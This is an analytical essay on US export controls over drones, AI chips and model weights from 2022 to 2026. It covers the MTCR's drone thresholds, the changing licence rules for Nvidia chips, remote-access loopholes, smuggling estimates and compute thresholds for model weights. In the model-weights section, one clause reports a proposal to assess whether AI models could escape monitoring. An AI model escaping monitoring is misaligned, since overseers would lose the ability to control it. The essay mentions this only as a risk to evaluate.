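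General Atomics is nevertheless selling the aircraft well. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts the value of MQ-9B deals signed by July 2026 at $12 billion, with several large purchases still undecided. This total doesn't show what the 2025 rule achieved, because it includes earlier orders and the 2020 policy already allowed such sales. Stone and Catchpole name the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe as likely customers. Sales to them would be better evidence of the rule's effect, because they had struggled to buy the best American drones before.

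### Civil drones and tariffs in 2026

Civil drones come under the Commerce Department. In June 2025 President Trump ordered it to make them easier to export, and it responded with two rules. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), took effect in January 2026 and covered two groups of drones:

- Drones that can fly for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and can cope with strong gusts, no longer needed a licence for most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Previously only Australia, Britain and Canada had this treatment.
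- Some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers could go to close partners without an individual licence, if the exporter met notification and reporting requirements. Drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km did not qualify.

BIS expected the January rule to save exporters only about 30 licence applications a year. The final rule of 13 August went much further. According to the law firm Steptoe, it raised the endurance threshold to three hours and dropped the gust test. Exporters can now ship a drone with an endurance under three hours and a range under 300 km to most countries without a licence. For example, a drone that flies for two hours at 100 km/h qualifies because it covers 200 km. One that flies for two hours and 50 minutes at 120 km/h covers 340 km, so it remains under the missile technology controls regardless of its payload.

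Exporters still need licences to send these drones to military users in China, Russia and some other countries. BIS also kept stricter controls on short-endurance drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, because someone could buy a cheap drone just to remove its expensive sensor.

BIS justified the August rule by citing foreign availability. It found that knowledge of how to build drones that fly for more than an hour was widespread, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026). Universities teach it openly and hobbyists share designs online. The foreign availability argument is much stronger for small drones than for large military ones, because a refused buyer can get an equivalent small drone almost anywhere, while few countries make anything comparable to an MQ-9.

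On the same day, President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones. From 3 September, importers pay 100 percent on drones that weigh more than 25 kg at take-off, drones with thermal cameras and some important parts. They pay 25 percent on lighter drones and, from February 2027, on further parts. The rate is capped at 15 percent for imports from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the European Union, and at 10 percent for those from Britain. To qualify for these lower rates, an importer must certify that substantially all critical components come from the United States or the listed allies. The list does not include China, the main target, or Israel and Turkey.

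The tariffs and the looser export rules both help build up an American drone industry. The MTCR's founders had tried to keep commercial advantage out of the controls, but by 2026 the United States was openly seeking it through its drone policy.

### Has the loosening reached missiles?

The United States relaxed its rules for drones in 2020 and for some missile exports in January 2025, the order Van Diepen warned of in 2018. But he was warning about a future decision by the MTCR's members, and the United States acted alone. It's also hard to show that the first change caused the second. The AUKUS pact, the war in Ukraine and competition with China would all have pushed Washington to arm its allies with missiles even if drones had never been an issue.

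The arguments about drones carried over to missiles. In explaining the January 2025 guidance, the National Security Council's spokesperson cited the "global availability" of precision-guided weapons, much as Ford had argued that drones were spreading anyway. A government that accepts this reasoning for drones has no obvious reason to reject it for missiles that many countries already make.

Some missile exports have gone ahead. Karako said in September 2025 that workers in Arizona were assembling Tomahawks under Japanese and Australian flags. Germany is buying Israel's Arrow 3, which shoots down ballistic missiles, after years of opposition from the State Department. American officials had treated interceptors like Arrow as a problem because a buyer could in principle turn their boosters into offensive missiles. But Japan, Australia and Germany are all MTCR members, and the guidelines have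 always allowed rare exceptions. Karako doubts that officials have meaningfully applied the January 2025 guidance. American rules for missile exports are looser, but there is little sign so far of a wider trade.

Karako would go much further, replacing the presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval for close allies and helping countries such as Japan and Australia build missile factories. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, other major allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. Wilson and Swope would separate drones from cruise missiles and perhaps take drones out of the MTCR altogether. Their suggested list of favoured countries includes Israel and Taiwan, which are not MTCR members.

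They argue that when missiles were inaccurate, a country that built long-range ones probably wanted nuclear warheads for them, since only a very large explosion could make up for a miss of several kilometres. Precise guidance has made missiles useful with ordinary explosives, so owning them is now weaker evidence of nuclear plans. Karako also argues that allies without good conventional missiles may seek nuclear weapons instead. He cites former Japanese prime minister Abe Shinzo's 2022 suggestion that Japan consider nuclear sharing with the United States. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* likewise presents looser controls as helping nuclear nonproliferation.

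The first part is persuasive. The second is plausible for Japan and South Korea but depends on what their governments would do, and a remark by a former prime minister is thin evidence of that. Karako's history also shows that allies have partners of their own and don't always share Washington's view of who should have missiles. The United States supplied Lance missiles to Israel in the 1970s, and in 1978 Taiwan tested a missile allegedly based on Lance technology and designs that Israel had passed on.

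Van Diepen raises a different problem with space rockets. Western governments have long opposed Iranian and North Korean satellite launches, arguing that a space rocket is essentially the same machine as a ballistic missile. The January 2025 guidance lets the United States support some non-members' space rockets but still generally not their missiles, so Iran can now point out that Washington itself distinguishes between the two.

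A limit of this kind can disappear in stages, as South Korea's limit on missile range did. In 1979, an agreement with the United States barred South Korea from building missiles with a range of more than 180 km. The limit had risen to 800 km by 2012, and the two governments abolished it in 2021. Each change was a response to what South Korea could already do or said it needed.

### What other members have done

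No other member is known to have announced a reinterpretation like the American ones, though Turkey may have changed its practice without announcing it. The Akıncı, a larger drone from the maker of the TB2, has an advertised payload of about 1,500 kg, three times the Category I threshold, and can fly for a day. Turkey has exported it to several countries, including Pakistan and Azerbaijan. These sales are hard to describe as rare exceptions. It is not publicly known whether the Turkish government treats them that way or has adopted its own rule.

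The American precedent may not have caused the Akıncı exports, even though they began after 2020. Turkey was already the fastest-growing supplier of armed drones and had strong commercial reasons to sell a larger model. The precedent may mainly have left the United States in a weak position to complain.

Russia is a more serious problem for the MTCR. It is a member, and in the months before Wilson and Swope wrote, the American secretary of state said there was reason to believe that Russia intended to share advanced space and satellite technology with North Korea. Helping North Korea build better missiles, unlike selling Reapers to Qatar, would go against the MTCR's central purpose. Wilson and Swope therefore want the other members to find a way to make decisions without Russia, or to form a separate group.

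The Congressional Research Service lists two countries outside the MTCR, China and the United Arab Emirates, as reported exporters of Category I drones. The Emirati government denied in 2018 that it produced or exported any.

### The MTCR in 2026

The MTCR does extremely well on the first test of durability. Its text still places a Reaper in the same category as a ballistic missile, almost forty years after governments wrote it, and none of the 35 members has left. This stability partly reflects an inability to make changes. According to the chronology in NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, members met in Russia in 2021, Switzerland in 2022 and Brazil in 2023, but the April 2024 revision of the control list changed only one technical note about iron alloys. Earlier revisions, such as the May 2018 one, had added new controls. SIPRI reports that the war in Ukraine was still affecting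 the work of the export control regimes in 2025.

The second test is whether members still refuse the sales they agreed to refuse. Results vary by item, but members mostly no longer refuse sales of large drones. The United States, the main exporter among the members, has stopped applying the presumption of denial to them, and Turkey exports the Akıncı. The United States followed the original drone rule for 33 years, with exceptions for allies, and the 800 km/h limit that replaced it lasted five years.

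Many of the controls on missiles remain in place. The United States still generally refuses to support non-members' acquisition of long-range missiles, and it rules out exports of complete factories. Members also continue to control the parts, materials and machines in Category II. Karako would abandon the presumption of denial for allies, but he thinks the control list remains a useful guide to what hostile countries should not get. He also wants members to keep refusing sales that another member has already refused.

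The old thresholds also remain in American law. Both of the 2026 rules for civil drones exclude any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km from their easier licensing. The 1987 threshold therefore still applies to exports of large cargo drones, although the State Department no longer relies on it when reviewing exports of armed MQ-9s.

On the third test, limiting the spread of the technology, the controls worked better for missiles than for drones. Karako credits the MTCR with slowing or reversing missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, and notes that its thresholds were the basis for deciding which missiles Libya could keep under a 2004 disarmament agreement. But Iran and North Korea, two of the countries the MTCR was meant to hold back, now supply weapons to Russia. RAND's 2018 count of ten countries operating large drones is almost certainly out of date, given Turkish exports.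 The American reinterpretations have added few countries to that number so far, because most of the new buyers they might have helped are still waiting for their aircraft or had already bought elsewhere.

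## 2022 to 2026: controls on AI chips

The MTCR's thresholds for drones have lasted since 1987 because any member can block a change. The United States controls AI chips through its own regulations, which it can rewrite without asking other governments. It has made four major changes since October 2022, some tightening the controls and others loosening them. For eighteen months it also declined to enforce a worldwide rule that remained in its regulations.

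### The first thresholds and the chips just below them

BIS released its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China, which officials would normally refuse, if it met two conditions:

- Its processing power, by the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

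The second condition existed because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave chips idle while results pass between them.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, but each counts for half as much, so the TPP is practically the same. The older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold.

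Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips without changing their processing power. It introduced the A800 for Chinese customers in November 2022 and the H800 in 2023.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
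| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

BIS closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the first rule's condition about connections, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. BIS put chips with somewhat lower figures in a second, less strictly controlled group.

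Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of both groups. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. It would have fallen into the second group with a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2.

Drone makers had done much the same with payloads, but outsiders often couldn't check their figures. A laboratory can measure a chip, and nobody needed to misdescribe the H20. Its advantage was its memory speed, which is higher than the H100's and which the thresholds did not count. When a chip runs a finished AI model, memory speed often matters more than the number of calculations the chip can do.

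The think tank IFP argued in *The H20 Problem* that the government was failing to enforce or adapt its existing controls. It wanted BIS to send Nvidia an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named export needs a licence. In April 2025, shortly after IFP published the piece, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it that H20 exports violated restrictions on supercomputers in China. The government had stopped the sales without changing the thresholds.

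### A worldwide rule that never applied

By then the United States had a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued a week before leaving office in January 2025. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on chips, added a control on the weights of certain AI models, and divided countries into three tiers.

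| Tier | Countries | Chips they could import |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The United States and close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Most other countries, such as India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | A national cap of 790,000,000 TPP |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap equals about 50,000 H100s. A country could double it by giving the United States certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule also required some buyers in the first tier to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that tier or give outsiders access to them over a network, according to JD Supra.

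Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The law firm O'Melveny noted that exporters could keep supplying countries that would have faced caps, but that the restrictions on China had not changed. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

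The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled on the press release a year later. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it under special procedures. Commerce argued that the release only started a process. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted this argument for the planned rescission but not for the decision to stop enforcement. GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress, because it applied to everyone from then on and left companies' duties without practical effect.

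GAO can't compel an agency to enforce a rule, and Commerce carried on as before. As with the American drone policy of 2020, the government changed its practice without amending the text. But the drone policy still required officials to review each sale, while Commerce's press release announced that it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule's licensing altogether.

It also created confusion about a separate control. Since 17 November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips, even for their sites in other countries. The Diffusion Rule had restated or reinforced some of BIS's earlier guidance, and after the press release exporters were unsure which parts of that guidance still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese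 companies' sites abroad applied.

The loophole had been open to Chinese companies for a year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites a claim that they acquired hundreds of thousands of chips through it, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number is unclear. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

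### The H20 and H200 go back on sale

In July 2025, three months after stopping exports of the H20, the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences to export the chip. In August President Trump confirmed that, in exchange, Nvidia would pay the United States 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

This time Beijing objected. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia earned only about $50 million from the chip in the quarter to October 2025.

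On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy a much better chip, the H200. It has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and faster memory. On 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

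These thresholds fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed new ones to stay within the limits. The rule names two examples, Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from its American rival AMD. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so it qualifies by a small margin.

An exporter had to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports to China would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed.
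- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer would screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter would list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory would test a sample from every shipment before it left the country.

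Most of these conditions protect American supply. Only the third deals with how anyone uses the chips after delivery, and it depends largely on the Chinese buyer.

The policy covered only exports from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so H200s bound for China first had to pass through the United States, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but would normally be refused one for Kuala Lumpur.

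Like the drone policy change, this one replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and left the control list unchanged. Ford had defended drone sales partly by arguing that other countries were selling drones anyway, whereas BIS justified its change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

Chinese officials reportedly blocked the first H200s in January 2026 and then approved purchases selectively. Sales eventually grew, and according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

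### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent one in, say, a Malaysian data centre. American law long permitted this. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions came well before anyone controlled AI chips as such. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) described remote access as a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round controls on physical exports.

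*Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data centre contractor Introl, reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, secured 15,000 through a Japanese provider. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200, and the United States has never licensed Blackwell data centre chips like these for sale to China.

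The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to treat some remote access as an export, but the Senate had not passed it by November.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the gap with a regulation released on 16 November 2026 and published on 19 November, when it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the regulation's two main controls on AI chips.

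The first adds five countries to those that need a licence for advanced chips: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, although the exporter must report the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs.

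The second applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so about 760 of them, or some 95 standard servers, reach the limit. A typical Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 are enough. By the same arithmetic, INF Tech's reported order was nearly seven times the limit and Tencent's was 45 times. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, it will take fewer chips to reach it as chips improve.

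The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings that it runs as one system. Small, separate sites would presumably stay below the limit, but they are much less useful for training a large model. The control also still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand starts with Thai customers and later rents its chips to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a licence.

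Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This warning should work best on operators that want to buy more American chips. BIS also exempted systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because it considers them less of a security threat. That distinction may be hard to maintain, since Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance a social media company, and both develop advanced AI models.

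The rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and caps, and restored older licence requirements for some countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It is narrower than the Diffusion Rule in most respects. Countries such as India have no cap on their imports. The worldwide control depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, and an exporter deceived by a front company lacks that knowledge.

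Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Why it came in November

Commerce promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, then published nothing for a year and a half. The immediate cause of the new rule was probably a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips. American officials were examining whether it had diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all export controls.

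Huang had been the most prominent advocate of selling chips to China. In AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), former Commerce official Kate Koren says he and Nvidia were "key drivers" of the argument for these sales and that the revelations had called that argument into question. The affair also exposed a dispute inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not. Trump described the disagreement as a choice between being friendly with China and having "a blowup" with it.

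The White House then bypassed Commerce. According to a BIS press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to publish it. The rule came three days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates about a week later (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

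China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Huang was back as chief executive by early December, but the rule was already affecting business. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean press reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for such projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled since the rule. White House adviser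 Kevin Hassett said the government would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

### How many chips got through

Few analysts doubt that AI chips were smuggled into China. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The wide range mostly reflects how little anyone outside the trade knew about it.

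SemiAnalysis now puts the total far higher, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The figure, which first appeared in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), excludes the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts it into as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes about one kilowatt per chip. The newest chips need closer to two kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, which would lower the number to about 750,000.

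SemiAnalysis sells the model behind this estimate to subscribers, so outsiders can check only the part that uses public trade statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. This gap proves little by itself, because Taiwan records a server's first destination while China records where it was made. A server shipped legally through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. Licensed H200s that travelled through the United States would also widen the gap.

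The prices are stronger evidence that the servers contained advanced AI chips. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a machine with eight advanced AI chips and far more than an ordinary server. The average jumped in 2026. Licensed H200s can't explain the increase, because they had to be shipped from the United States.

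Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the public figures for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that smuggling is happening on a very large scale, but not a total of 750,000 chips or more, which rests on the firm's private data. Even 220,000 chips is more than four times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a country.

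### China's own chips

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Its Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500, or four fifths of an H200's. Huawei's bigger problem is making enough chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* reports that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 in 2026, double its 2025 output, but that China could make enough high-bandwidth memory for only 275,000 to 300,000. It also cites estimates that 5 to 20 percent of the Ascend chips made in China work, compared with 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These are a contractor's second-hand figures from early in the year, and Huawei may have stockpiled foreign memory. If they are roughly right, 300,000 Ascends would supply as much processing power as 240,000 H200s, which is about the same as the suspicious trade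 in the public statistics.

Other evidence of Chinese progress is less direct. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its monthly capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026. But that figure covers all of SMIC's chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Xiang Ligang, an expert Tao cites, says the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, remain a bottleneck. The United States and its allies keep these machines from China.

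The total compute in each country is uncertain for similar reasons. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the processing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15 percent. Epoch counted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company does not count as Chinese. A cluster of smuggled chips may not appear at all. Chinese developers probably had more compute than their country's share suggests, though still much less than their American rivals.

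### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

The best evidence that the controls slowed China down is that Chinese buyers pay smugglers and send data to Indonesia. They would do neither if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has good reason to play down the effect of American restrictions, yet Tao's article there quotes Xiang as saying the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". The article also cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, along with limits on distillation, could widen that gap through 2027.

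The same article includes arguments that the controls speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expects that a long halt in H200 sales would push companies towards domestic chips, and another expert says that Huawei's chips can already handle many of the tasks involved in running trained models. An open-source project that runs AI models on Huawei's chips now supports V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. As more companies adapt their software to Huawei's hardware, it becomes easier for others to leave Nvidia.

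These readings are compatible because they concern different periods and different uses. Controls can leave China short of chips for training this year and still give Huawei customers, revenue and experience that make it stronger in 2030. Levine and Smith's model of arms production predicts this kind of response. But the claim that the controls created China's chip industry is overstated, as was the similar claim about drones. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the first AI chip rule, although the company was already under other American restrictions.

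If American refusals to sell chips lead China to replace them with its own, then allowing H200 sales should slow that shift. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the new policy did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips, but it reached this conclusion only about a month after the policy took effect, too soon to see new or cancelled factories. Beijing also limited purchases of both the H20 and the H200, which suggests that it would have protected Huawei's market to some extent whatever Washington did.

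Chip controls, such as refusing to sell the H200, give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, but controls on chipmaking equipment, such as advanced lithography machines, make it harder for Huawei to fill their orders. Much of the time gained so far probably comes from the equipment controls and the shortage of memory. If so, selling more Nvidia chips to China would relieve its shortage of compute without doing much to slow its domestic chip industry.

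The frequent changes in American policy may have encouraged Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips as much as the refusals themselves. The companies lost access to the A100 and H100 in 2022, the A800 and H800 in 2023, the H20 in April 2025 and the H200 in November 2026. Twice during that period, Washington put a chip back on sale. A company planning a data centre to run for five years has to consider whether it can still buy matching chips in the second year, and if it buys from Huawei, that doesn't depend on Washington's next decision.

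## 2025 to 2026: controls on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models as well as chips. It added the weights to the American control list under a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. Chip controls limit who can train such a model, but they do not stop a developer that has already trained one from sending the weights abroad, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

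### What ECCN 4E091 covered

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are closed-weight, meaning their developers keep the weights private. A cluster of 50,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about two months to perform that many operations. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the rule. BIS had apparently set the threshold just above the compute used to train existing models and expected developers to cross it soon.

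The rule (BIS, 2025) required a licence to send covered weights to any country. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security requirements. The facility could not be in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A French company could therefore have kept the weights in a secure data centre in India, but an Indian company that wanted the same file would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule was stricter about weights than about chips, which Indian companies could import up to a national cap.

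The entry also applied to a foreign developer's weights if the developer trained a covered model in a data centre with advanced chips subject to US rules. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, even after fine-tuning or compressing the model. BIS would have found it very hard to detect such a transfer, since neither company would be American and no goods would cross a border.

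Open-weight models were exempt, so a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could legally have published them for everyone. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to complete one sale, but the exemption left publication, the most complete form of proliferation, uncontrolled.

BIS also took account of what buyers could already download. The entry did not cover a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose matching that model would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ could then be exported freely, because a refused buyer could download something at least roughly as good. This was in effect an automatic test of foreign availability, which the MTCR has never had. But the test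 could only loosen the control, because the threshold would stay at or above 10²⁶ even if developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, including its new entry for model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry stayed on the control list until a November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes. It had been on the list for 22 months and was never enforced.

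### What the threshold would have missed

In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had written about Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the model was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note on his blog. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. If all future models had been much bigger, the threshold would soon have covered every leading American model.

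Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is the developer's own figure. It includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Even if BIS had enforced ECCN 4E091, Anthropic would have needed no licence under it to send the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad.

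The exceptions may have included the most powerful models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Fable 5 could have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that newer training methods get the same result with about a third as many. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ operations, so the entry would have covered Fable 5 but might not have covered an equally capable successor.

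*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025, an equally capable model would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The MTCR's 500 kg payload figure has stayed relevant much longer than a fixed compute threshold would, because the weight of a simple nuclear warhead does not fall every year.

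Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for regulating large developers. When it earlier supported a California safety law that uses 10²⁶, it called that figure a starting point. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, dividing the threshold by ten makes up for only about fifteen months of progress.

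A threshold based on training compute is also hard to check. Developers usually keep the number of operations secret, and McCandlish says outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. BIS would have had to rely largely on what developers reported, much as other governments rely on a drone maker's declared payload. An inspector can at least weigh a drone, whereas counting the weights in a model file doesn't by itself reveal how long the developer trained the model.

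Testing what a model can do would be a more direct way to decide whether to control it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan therefore thinks a limit should not be based on pretraining loss alone. He proposes combining tests of finished models with assessments of whether they could escape monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research. Export officials would find this standard harder to apply than a count of operations. Test results depend on the test, the tools the model can use and how hard the tester tries, so an exporter and an official could reach different answers in good faith.

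### The directive of June 2026

The American government's first enforced control on particular AI models did not use a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show powerful models to the government before release. Anthropic then released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had safeguards to prevent its use for cyberattacks, among other things.

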